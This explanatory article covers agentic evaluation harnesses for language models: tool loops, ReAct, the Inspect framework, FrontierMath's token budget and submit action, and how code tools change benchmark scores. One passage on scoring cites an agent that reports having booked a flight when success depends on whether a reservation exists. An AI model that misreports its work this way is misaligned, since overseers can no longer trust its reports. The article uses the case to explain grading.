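# Agentic evaluation harnesses for language models: tools, token budgets and submit actions

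## What is an agentic evaluation harness?

An agentic evaluation harness is software that runs a language model through a test in which the model can act before it answers. The harness gives the model a task and a set of tools, carries out the actions the model requests, stops the run when it reaches a limit, and records and grades the answer. Researchers use harnesses to measure how well models repair software, find security holes or solve hard mathematics problems.

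The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way to check success, so that different models can answer the same questions. The result is normally the share of tasks that the model solved. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school-level word problems with numerical answers. FrontierMath consists of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and is run on new models by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI.

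### How a model that only writes text can act

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account in a single call. It retains nothing between calls. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by writing s for the full state of a run and c(s) for the part of it that the surrounding software puts into the context. The model has access only to c(s), so a call that continues earlier work must include the relevant earlier text.

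Such a model can still run a program, because the harness runs it on the model's behalf. Along with the task, the harness sends the model each available tool's name, what it does, and what inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and input values. For example, if the task requires the number of primes below one million, the model writes a request for the Python tool containing a few lines of code. The harness executes the code and adds the output (78,498) to the conversation, and the model reads it when the harness next calls it. Code from a model may delete files or never finish, so the harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep mistakes from spreading.

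A whole run repeats this exchange many times:

```
messages = [instructions, task]
answer = none

while answer is none and no limit is reached:
    reply = model(messages, tool_descriptions)
    add reply to messages
    for each tool_call in reply:
        if tool_call is submit:
            answer = tool_call.input
        else:
            result = run tool_call in sandbox
            add result to messages
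    if reply contains no tool_call:
        add "continue, or submit your answer" to messages

score = scorer(answer, target)
save messages and score to log
```

Each pass through the loop is a turn, in which the harness calls the model once and the model produces one message. A trajectory is the full record of a run on one task. The limit may apply to tokens, messages, time or money.

Evaluators differ in how they handle a reply that doesn't call a tool. *Custom Agents*, a documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, gives a minimal loop that ends when this happens. The institute's standard agent sends a reminder instead, because models sometimes write that they are about to use a tool and then fail to call it. With the reminder, this mistake uses up one turn instead of ending the run.

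The list of messages also grows with every turn, and the harness resends it each time. A long run can fill the context window. The harness must then stop, drop old messages, or apply compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version.

### The older kind: one question, one answer

Evaluation harnesses existed before models could use tools in this way. One of the most widely used, the Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), typically gives the model a single question and then identifies its answer. For multiple-choice questions, it can select the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. For free text, it searches the output for a pattern such as "Answer: X".

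The grading is this mechanical because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic judges of whether two wordings mean the same thing are language models, the kind of system the evaluator is testing. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop lm-eval, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Multiple choice and pattern matching avoid it by limiting answers to those a simple program can check.

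The drawback is that the score mixes knowledge with the ability to follow a format. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options. The model scored 72.4% when the harness rated the text of each option as a continuation of the question. It scored 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when the options were listed under letters and the model had to answer with a letter. Epoch AI has seen models score below chance. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science benchmark, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs because answers in the wrong format earned nothing, even when the choice was right.

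Long written reasoning makes extraction harder still, because the text may contain several candidate answers before the last one. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied different extraction rules to five open reasoning models. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under a strict rule that accepts only a few set phrases and 89.6% under a more permissive one. A careful evaluator would have noticed that a score as extreme as 3.3% was wrong, but changes in ranking are more worrying because they look plausible. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the strict rule ranked the smallest of three Qwen3 models first, while a broader version of the same rule ranked the middle one first. When Jo and colleagues instead called each model a second time, giving it its own reasoning and the prefix "Answer:", the three models ranked in order of size.

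In an agentic harness, the model gives its answer through a dedicated submit action, so no rule has to find the answer in the reasoning. More importantly, the harness can measure whether a model can run an experiment, read the error message and try something else, while a single-question harness measures only what the model can produce in one attempt from memory and written reasoning.

### ReAct, where the loop comes from

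The loop in its present form goes back to ReAct, a method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) developed at Princeton and Google. *ReAct* cites an earlier model that could act, WebGPT, which browsed the web to answer questions but relied on special training. The ReAct method needed only a prompt, and it let the model reason in words between actions.

In ReAct's notation, an agent at step t has a context c(t) = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An element of L, called a "thought", joins the context and so affects every later choice, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. A thought might break the question into parts, or note that a search failed and propose another.

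The experiments used Google's PaLM-540B, without further training for the main results. They tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and Fever, a set of claims to verify. The prompt contained six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for Fever, which the researchers wrote by hand as sequences of thought, action and observation. The model could take three actions, each written as plain text: `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on that page containing the string, and `finish[answer]` ended the task. Runs stopped after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever because longer runs brought no improvement.

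ReAct's results were mixed. On Fever, it reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but has no tools. On HotpotQA, it scored slightly lower than chain-of-thought prompting, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Versions that acted without writing out thoughts scored lower than ReAct on both (58.9% and 25.7%). The best scores, 64.6% and 35.1%, came from hybrids that switched between ReAct and a majority vote over many chain-of-thought answers.

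Yao and colleagues then read 200 trajectories to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures they examined under chain-of-thought and none under ReAct. Of the ReAct failures, 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful, and 47% were reasoning errors, including endlessly repeating the same thought and action. So even in the first experiments, the tool changed the kind of mistakes a model made as well as the number. A weak search tool could also lower the score, and this one was weak on purpose, to imitate a person using Wikipedia.

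Current harnesses keep the structure but drop most of the prompt. Models now make tool calls in a structured form that software can read directly, and a short instruction generally replaces the worked examples. The `finish` action has become the submit action. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, this design is the most common in agent frameworks and the baseline against which evaluators should measure anything more elaborate. *ReAct Agent* also reports that it is surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that does better across varied tasks. This claim is based on developers' experience and is given without figures, but it helps explain why so many evaluations start from the same few lines of code.

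### Inspect

Much of that code now comes from *Inspect*, an open-source framework for building evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute first released in May 2024 and develops with Meridian Labs. It includes the loop, connections to more than 20 model providers, sandboxes and over 200 ready-made evaluations.

An evaluation in Inspect is a task, which brings together a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). The solver is whatever produces an answer from the input. It can be a single call to the model or an agent that works through many turns with tools. The scorer compares the outcome with the target. Two examples from the documentation show how much the same frame can hold:

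| Part | SimpleQA (factual questions) | Capture the flag (computer security) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Short questions with reference answers | Challenges, each with a secret string, the "flag", on a computer system |
| Solver | `generate()`: one call to the model | `react()`: the tool loop, with up to three submissions |
| Tools | None | A command line and a to-do list |
| Sandbox | None | A Docker container |
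| Scorer | A language model compares the answer with the reference | A program checks that the submission contains the flag |

In this scheme, the older single-question test is a special case in which the solver makes one call and has no tools. Pattern matching is also still used. Inspect's tutorial includes a mathematics scorer that looks for a line beginning "ANSWER:" and marks the response wrong if there is none. If it finds one, it uses a language model to check whether expressions such as 2x+3 and 3+2x are equivalent. Unless the evaluator names another model, the grader in that example is the same model that is being tested, and the final percentage does not show this.

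Inspect logs each sample's model calls, tool calls, changes to the state of the run, and scoring steps, according to the institute's documentation. A reader can open the log in a viewer and see whether a model failed because it could not do the mathematics or because a tool crashed. The log may still not show whether an agent succeeded. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. For such tasks, the scorer has to examine the environment as well as the agent's last message.

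Epoch AI runs its own evaluations, including FrontierMath, on Inspect and publishes task definitions and many of its logs. For FrontierMath, it shows model traces for only ten public questions. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would retire its in-house framework after a three-month trial. The UK AI Security Institute reports that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect. Common software makes it easier for one group to rerun another's test, but it does not by itself make their scores comparable, because two groups can run the same benchmark in Inspect with different tools, prompts and limits.

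### Harness, scaffold and protocol

The terms for these differences are not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the field's vocabulary as changing faster than people's shared understanding of it, and cites "harness" and "scaffold" as a prime example. Anthropic distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the tests from start to finish, from an agent harness or scaffold, which lets the model act as an agent. Zhang and colleagues use "execution harness" for roughly the latter.

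Here, "harness" means all the software that runs an evaluation, which is everything in the pseudocode except the model. The scaffold is the part of the harness that drives the model. It consists of the instructions, the choice of tools, the method for handling a growing conversation, the reminder after a reply without a tool call, and the rule for stopping. The protocol is the set of rules for a run, such as how many tokens the model may use, how many attempts it gets, whether it gets feedback that a submission was wrong, and what counts as correct. An evaluator can change the scaffold or the protocol independently, for example by doubling the token budget, and either change can affect the score even though the model is the same.

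A benchmark score therefore measures a model run in a particular way. Zhang and colleagues write the score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H, and object that leaderboards usually list it with M alone. They argue that on long tasks H often matters at least as much as the choice among leading models. That claim needs separate evidence, but scores depend on H even in tests without tools. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an announced score of 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot tell which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the model's output). Reports of agentic runs may also leave out the tools, the budget and the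 submission rule.

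## How does a harness take a model through one hard mathematics problem?

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reproduces the prompt that every model receives, which describes FrontierMath's tools, token budget and submit action. A reader can use the prompt to follow a run from the first message to the score.

### The benchmark and who paid for it

FrontierMath contains 338 original problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1–3 hold 295 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes these as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 holds 43 research-level problems. Twelve problems are public, and published scores normally cover only the private ones.

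A program must be able to check each answer, which might be an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. In *FrontierMath*, the benchmark's announcement, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) add that problems should be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of getting the right answer without doing the mathematics. The answer to one public problem, as its author first worded it, was 281,718,171,540.

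OpenAI funded the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It also has the solutions, except for about 50 that Epoch AI holds back to test models on answers no developer has seen. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about this arrangement, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have told them.

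The held-back solutions allow a rough check on whether the access matters. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-back ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-back ones. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. If access gave a large advantage, the model should have scored higher on the problems with available solutions in both cases, but with only 20 held-back problems in Tier 4, a small advantage could easily go unnoticed.

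### Working with the Python tool

A problem much too easy for FrontierMath is enough to show how the harness works. The task is to count the invertible 2×2 matrices over the field with five elements. The field consists of the numbers 0 to 4 with arithmetic modulo 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is invertible when ad − bc is not 0 modulo 5.

The harness sends the model the rules, the problem and the type of answer it expects, which here is an integer. Epoch AI recommends in the prompt that the model begin with a plan and, to help it stay on track, summarize its main findings from time to time. The model notes that each of the four entries can take five values. That gives 5⁴ = 625 matrices, few enough to check them all, so it calls the Python tool with this code:

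```
from itertools import product

count = 0
for a, b, c, d in product(range(5), repeat=4):
    if (a*d - b*c) % 5 != 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The harness runs the code and returns 480. It returns only printed output and error messages, so if the last line had not printed the result, the model would have received nothing and needed another turn to find out why.

The tool is stateless, so every call starts with no variables and no imported modules. If the model followed up with `print(count == 24*20)`, it would get an error, because `count` no longer exists. Epoch AI stresses this rule in the prompt but does not explain it. The likely benefit is that each call is self-contained. Someone reading the log can rerun it alone, a variable left over from forty turns earlier cannot corrupt a result, and a crash destroys no earlier work. However, the model uses more tokens because it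 must resend its definitions whenever it needs them, and it can carry a result forward only by copying the printed output into new code.

Each call can run for at most 30 seconds, on what the prompt describes as typical commodity hardware for 2025. The loop above needs a tiny fraction of that time, but a Python loop could not get through the more than 150 billion 4×4 matrices over the same field before the limit. A model that knows some linear algebra can instead calculate the answer directly as (5⁴ − 1)(5⁴ − 5)(5⁴ − 25)(5⁴ − 125) = 116,064,000,000.

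This is probably part of the purpose of the time limit, along with keeping costs down, although Epoch AI doesn't give a reason for it. In a caveat to a related benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI warns that a company could spend a month of supercomputer time on a search and solve a problem with less insight than its author expected. The 30-second limit is only a partial defense because it applies to each call separately, so a model can split a search across calls and continue until its tokens run out.

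Besides Python's standard library, the model has eight packages:

| Package | Version | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| sympy | 1.13.3 | Symbolic algebra |
| numpy | 2.1.3 | Calculations with arrays of numbers |
| scipy | 1.15.2 | Numerical methods, such as optimization and integration |
| mpmath | 1.3.0 | Decimal calculations to any chosen precision |
| gmpy2 | 2.2.1 | Fast arithmetic with very large integers |
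| galois | 0.4.4 | Finite fields, such as the one in the example |
| pyadic | 0.2.3 | p-adic numbers, which are important in number theory |
| networkx | 3.4.2 | Graphs and networks |

The prompt includes the version numbers. Epoch AI does not say why, but functions change between versions, so the numbers should help a model write code that runs the first time. They also help anyone rebuilding the same environment.

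### Submitting the answer

The prompt includes advice to verify the answer before submitting it. Rerunning the same loop would repeat any mistake in it, so the model counts in a different way. The first row can be any of the 25 possible pairs except (0, 0), which leaves 24 choices. The second row can be any pair except the five multiples of the first row, which leaves 20. The total is 24 × 20 = 480, which matches the program's result.

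The model now writes a short explanation, as the prompt requires, and calls the `submit_answer` tool. The input to this tool is the code of a Python function named `answer`:

```
def answer():
    return 480
```

The function must take no parameters, print nothing and contain no comments. The harness runs it, again for at most 30 seconds, and a verification script compares the returned value with the stored solution. The two match, so the model gets 1 point.

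For this problem, the plain text "480" would have worked just as well. A function is useful when the answer is a large matrix or a complicated symbolic expression, because code can construct the object exactly and the scorer can then compare mathematical objects instead of text. Besiroglu and colleagues require every problem to be automatically verifiable, but it is an inference that this is why answers are submitted as functions. The ban on printing presumably keeps stray text away from the returned value. The ban on comments is harder to explain, but it may just keep submissions short.

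Since the submission is code, it can do part of the calculation when it is scored. `return (5**2 - 1) * (5**2 - 5)` would earn the point, and so would a function containing the whole loop over 625 matrices. This may be why the scoring run has a time limit, which Epoch AI again doesn't explain. Without the limit, a model could submit a search that takes a week, and the scorer would have to run it to the end.

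A wrong answer and no answer both earn 0 points, so the model loses nothing by submitting its best conjecture, however weak. Unlike on a multiple-choice test, this rule can hardly raise scores through lucky guesses, because the answers are so hard to guess. However, the score doesn't distinguish a model that knows it is stuck from one that is confidently wrong. The explanation before the submission doesn't count toward the score either, so it is presumably useful only to people who read the log.

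### Running out of tokens

The matrix problem would take perhaps a few thousand tokens, but a model may use hundreds of thousands trying different approaches to a real FrontierMath problem. The prompt requires the model to call `submit_answer` in its next message once it has used 660,000 tokens. At 1,000,000 tokens, the conversation ends immediately, even if the model hasn't submitted an answer. Input and output tokens both count, so the earlier conversation counts again each time the harness resends it.

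Epoch AI says it forces a submission to give the model the best chance of submitting before the hard limit, but warns in the prompt that this is not guaranteed. A run that ends without a submission receives no credit, even if the model had already found the answer and was only checking it.

The reserve of 340,000 tokens between the two limits is much larger than one message seems to need, probably because a harness of this kind can measure a message only after the model has finished writing it. Suppose a model has used 650,000 tokens. It can still take an ordinary turn, in which the harness resends a long conversation and the model reasons at length before its next tool call. If that turn uses 100,000 tokens, the count reaches 750,000, which still leaves room for the forced answer. With a reserve of only 50,000, the run would have ended with no answer.

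The reserve also means that a model can use only about 660,000 tokens of its nominal budget to explore. The last third is held back so that the model can still submit an answer.

### How the budget grew

The first FrontierMath harness already let models run Python code and revise their approach. Besiroglu and colleagues write that it gave models ample thinking time, but they don't state a number of tokens. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

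Epoch AI later moved to different code, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes. OpenAI used its own setup for its published o3 and o3-mini scores. Through most of 2025, Epoch AI's standard budget was 100,000 tokens per problem, a tenth of the present one. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 exceeded this budget on 3% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and scored 25%. With a budget ten times as large, it never reached the limit and scored 29%.

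The four-point gain is slightly larger than the share of problems on which GPT-5 had run out of tokens, so the extra tokens on those problems cannot explain all of it. Chance variation between the two runs could account for the rest. If the harness also forced early submission under the smaller budget, GPT-5 may have submitted some answers too soon.

Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold on November 13, 2025, saying that models were increasingly exceeding the old limit. It then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so a score from before that date may reflect the smaller budget. The limits have not changed since. Epoch AI kept the same prompt when it released a corrected set of problems in June 2026, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* shows identical rules for the easier tiers.

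Scores rose quickly while the limits stayed fixed. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. On the corrected problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% with Epoch AI's standard scaffold, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), gives a more exact figure of 97.6%, which would correspond to 40 of the 41 private problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025.

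Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. 量子位 explains that this means each problem has been solved by at least one model in at least one run. No model has to solve them all in the same run, so a tier can be "fully solved" while the best score is below 100%.

Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote that last problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. He could tell because he read the solution. The scorer only runs `answer()` and checks the value, so a shortcut that produced the right number would have earned the same point.

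### A harness for unsolved problems

Epoch AI had meanwhile begun a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The benchmark has no stored solutions to compare answers with, so each problem comes with a verifier, a program that tests whether a proposed solution has the required properties. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M₂₃. A computer can check a candidate quickly, but nobody has found one that works.

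The pilot version had 14 problems and no scaffold. Epoch AI entered the problems into the web apps of GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could generally solve "warm-up" variants with known solutions, which showed that they understood the instructions. On the open problems, they sometimes kept trying optimization methods where a more conceptual approach was probably necessary, and sometimes recognized that the problem was open and gave up. Epoch AI concluded that models might need much more time and resources, and started work on a scaffold for longer attempts.

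Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, working outside Epoch AI, produced the first solution when they used GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI then reproduced the success in its new scaffold, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve the problem at least some of the time. It is unclear how much the scaffold contributed, because these models were also newer than the ones in the pilot.

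Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the scaffold as it stood at the benchmark's full launch in July 2026. It differs from the harness for Tiers 1–4 in nearly every respect:

| | Tiers 1–4 | Open Problems, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Python | Python, command line, web search |
| Budget | 1,000,000 tokens, input and output together | 1,000,000 output tokens |
| As the run gets long | Forced submission from 660,000 tokens | Compaction when necessary |
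| Grading | Comparison with a known solution | Verifier, then confirmation by a mathematician |

Although the two budgets look the same, the Open Problems scaffold allows much longer runs. It counts only the text the model produces, so the harness can resend a long conversation any number of times without using up the budget. Compaction keeps these longer runs going.

Epoch AI does not explain its choice of tools. A command line presumably lets a model write and run larger programs than it could in isolated 30-second calls, and web search gives it access to the papers a mathematician would read. Web search is less risky here than on an ordinary benchmark because there should be no published solution to find. Epoch AI removes a problem once somebody solves it so that models can't look up the answer.

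Each model gets four runs per problem. One success is enough, because the benchmark records whether AI has solved a problem at all and doesn't give individual models a percentage score. Four failures are harder to interpret, because some problems may have no solution of the required form. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of at least 10% of the problems and probably less than 40%, based on very rough guesses about each one. As of the July launch, only OpenAI had bought access to the verifiers, though this time Epoch AI owns the benchmark.

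A still newer harness limits how much money a system can spend. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems from those associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem. The system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A correct guess without a proof earns nothing, which fixes the problem raised in Pantone's comment. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none.

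Adamczewski and Bloom argue for a fixed, published budget because announcements of AI breakthroughs in mathematics often omit how many attempts were needed and what they cost. A dollar limit makes the cost explicit, but it also lets a model with cheaper tokens use more of them, and a change in a developer's prices would change the test.

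## What do code interpreters and computer algebra systems add to a score?

A code tool usually raises a model's score on hard mathematics and physics problems. In the main comparisons of the same model with and without one, the change ranges from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 28. Evaluators disagree about whether the extra points should count when a model computes an answer instead of finding the mathematical idea that the test was meant to elicit.

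### What the tools do

Language models make mistakes when they multiply long numbers in writing, and they can avoid these by using Python, whose integers are exact at any size. Python can also check every case of a finite problem, as it did with the 625 matrices over the field with five elements. If there are too many cases, the model can test a sample to look for a pattern or a counterexample. It can also use code to check a result it reached by reasoning. In one run described in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), the model derived √3 as a candidate value from a simple case, then used code to explore other cases numerically.

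A computer algebra system works with exact mathematical expressions, so it can factor a polynomial or solve an equation for x without turning anything into decimals. SymPy is a fairly small system that runs as a Python package. SageMath is much larger and gives Python-style access to several specialist programs, including GAP for group theory, PARI/GP for number theory and Singular for polynomials. Magma and Mathematica have similar capabilities.

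The number √(5 + 2√6) shows how numerical and symbolic computation differ. Ordinary Python arithmetic gives 3.14626436994197 for both this number and √2 + √3, which suggests that they are equal but doesn't prove it. A computer algebra system can square √2 + √3 and get exactly 5 + 2√6, which proves they are equal because both are positive. Different numbers can also look identical at ordinary precision. For example, e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth away from a whole number, and a calculation needs about 30 digits to show the gap, roughly twice as many as ordinary floating-point numbers carry.

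*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) describes a longer example, in which GPT-5.5 used SageMath on a problem about knots. The task was to find formulas for the torsion order and the second torsion order, two whole numbers that describe each knot in a family with parameters p and k. SageMath has no command for either, so GPT-5.5 computed a standard invariant, the Alexander polynomial, for p = 2 to 6 and looked at the gaps between its exponents. The largest gaps were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. Using a known connection between these gaps and the torsion order, the model conjectured that the torsion order is p − 1.

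For the second torsion order, it built matrices of polynomials from the same gaps, simplified them with SageMath, and found that the results for p from 4 to 8 matched (p − 2)/2, rounded down. It had used only k = 1, so it then tried other values to see whether the patterns held. A mathematician might begin the same way, but would still have to prove the formulas.

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces the idea of passing calculations to a program back to two methods from 2022, PAL and Program of Thoughts, in which the model wrote its reasoning as a program and an interpreter ran it. ToRA (2023) trained open models to alternate between written reasoning and calls to tools such as SymPy, which is close to what current harnesses do.

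### How the settings of the tool affect a run

Neither the FrontierMath tool nor the SageMath tool that Snopov and Magai built keeps variables between calls. They tested 15 systems, and 2,547 calls raised a Python exception. Of these, 664 were name errors, typically because the model used a variable from an earlier call. Claude Opus 4.7 never made this mistake, while DeepSeek 3.2 made it 151 times, so the same rule wastes many turns for some models and none for others. The sandbox in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) keeps variables and imports, so a model can extend an earlier calculation. That design would probably have prevented most of the name errors.

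It also matters whether the tool returns error messages. If a harness passed on only the printed output, a model could not tell a crashed program from one that lacked a print statement. In the knot problem, GPT-5.5's first attempt to extract the exponents failed with a type error, and the model corrected its code. The share of failed calls followed by a successful one ranged from 16% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 69–77% for a group that included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 produced 248 of the study's 336 syntax errors because it kept putting a loop after a semicolon on the same line, which Python doesn't allow.

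Snopov and Magai stopped any call that ran longer than 45 seconds. Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 rarely recovered, partly because they retried variants of a computation that could not finish in that time. A longer limit would let some slow calculations finish, but it would also make it easier to solve a problem by trying every case.

The choice of packages involves a similar tradeoff. FrontierMath provides SymPy but not SageMath, GAP or PARI, so a model that needs a specialist algorithm from one of these may have to write it from scratch. However, a larger system gives a model more ways to make errors. Snopov and Magai attribute the most common exceptions in their study, 786 type errors, to Sage's own system of mathematical objects. They also gave the models a tool for looking up documentation, but 11 of the 15 models used it at most ten times across all 133 problems.

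Licences also limit the choice of computer algebra system. SageMath, GAP and PARI/GP are free, so an evaluator can install them in any number of sandboxes and an outsider can rebuild the same environment. Magma and Mathematica require a licence, which makes both tasks harder.

Finally, a harness may shorten long output. A careless loop can print a million lines, which could use up the whole token budget. If the harness cuts the output, it should add a notice. Otherwise the model may count the items in a partial list as if it were complete. Epoch AI's prompt for FrontierMath doesn't mention a limit on output length.

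### How much scores rise

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition problems, with and without the Python tool that each model's developer provides. Snopov and Magai used 133 problems from recent research mathematics and allowed up to 15 tool calls on each. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, ran GPT-5 five times on each of 70 unpublished physics problems. Physicists wrote the problems to resemble warm-up projects for new graduate students.

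| Study | Model | Without tools | With code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues: competition mathematics, Python | o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | +12.5 |
| | GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | −1.3 |
| Snopov and Magai: research mathematics, SageMath | Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | +27.8 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | +7.5 |
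| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | +7.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues: research physics, Python | GPT-5 | 5.7% | 10.6% | +4.9 |

The average gain was 5.5 points in competition mathematics and 9.7 points in research mathematics. The competition average is misleading because o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for more than four fifths of it. The other five models gained just over 1 point on average, and GPT-4.1-mini's small loss could easily be chance.

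On the physics problems, code also made GPT-5 more reliable. The model solved three of the 70 problems in at least four of five runs without tools, and six with Python. On the one public problem, about quantum error detection, it was correct in none of five runs without tools and in four of five with Python. Adding web search to Python raised the average score only from 10.6% to 12.6%, as Zhu and colleagues intended by writing problems whose answers could not be found online. The scores are old, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that the leading physics benchmarks are now nearly saturated. The comparison is still useful because it tests code alone before adding search.

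Both mathematics studies probably overstate how much code helps with mathematics in general, because they use problems chosen to suit code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used a language model to pick problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Snopov and Magai kept problems for which experiments in SageMath were feasible. Even on these problems, the gain varied by field. The average score rose from 41% to 60% in combinatorics, where a program can often list all the cases, but by only 2.2 points on partial differential equations. Surprisingly, the strongest closed models didn't improve in group theory, although SageMath covers it well through GAP. No model solved more than 44% of the group theory problems.

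Models also work for longer when they have tools, which makes the tools' own effect harder to isolate. Qwen 3.7-Max wrote about 2,300 tokens per problem without tools and used 99 times as many with them. Some of its 28-point gain may come from the extra reasoning, and testing this would require a run without tools that used a similar number of tokens. Snopov and Magai acknowledge that they can't credit the gains to SageMath alone, because the runs with tools also had a different prompt, a documentation tool and the agent loop.

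Small differences in this study, such as GPT-5.5's gain of ten problems, call for particular caution. The scorer first used SymPy to check whether each answer matched the reference, but this check often rejected correct answers written in a different form. A panel of three language models then reviewed the rejected answers. For each model tested, 23% to 44% of the solutions that earned credit did so only because of the panel. GPT-5.5 was on the panel and was also one of the models tested.

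Tools can change the gap between models as well as their scores. Qwen 3.7-Max was 24 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, but 4 points behind with SageMath. A leaderboard that compared one model's score with tools to another's score without them could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, with "no tools" and 26.3% on FrontierMath "with python tool only". These labels help prevent a false comparison, but they don't show what Python contributed, because the article doesn't report either benchmark both with and without it. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, gives two early FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3-mini: 20% with eight tries and 32% with a Python tool. The two runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap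 is weak evidence about Python's effect.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, is even less informative about the effect of code, because developers usually report scores with several tools at once. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to the third-party summary *Humanity’s Last Exam*, but the tools included web search as well as code. Kimi reports 44.9% for its K2 Thinking model with search, Python and web browsing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 42.7% to 60.0% with tools, according to the database page *HLE With Tools*, which notes that DeepSeek's model card doesn't specify which tools were used.

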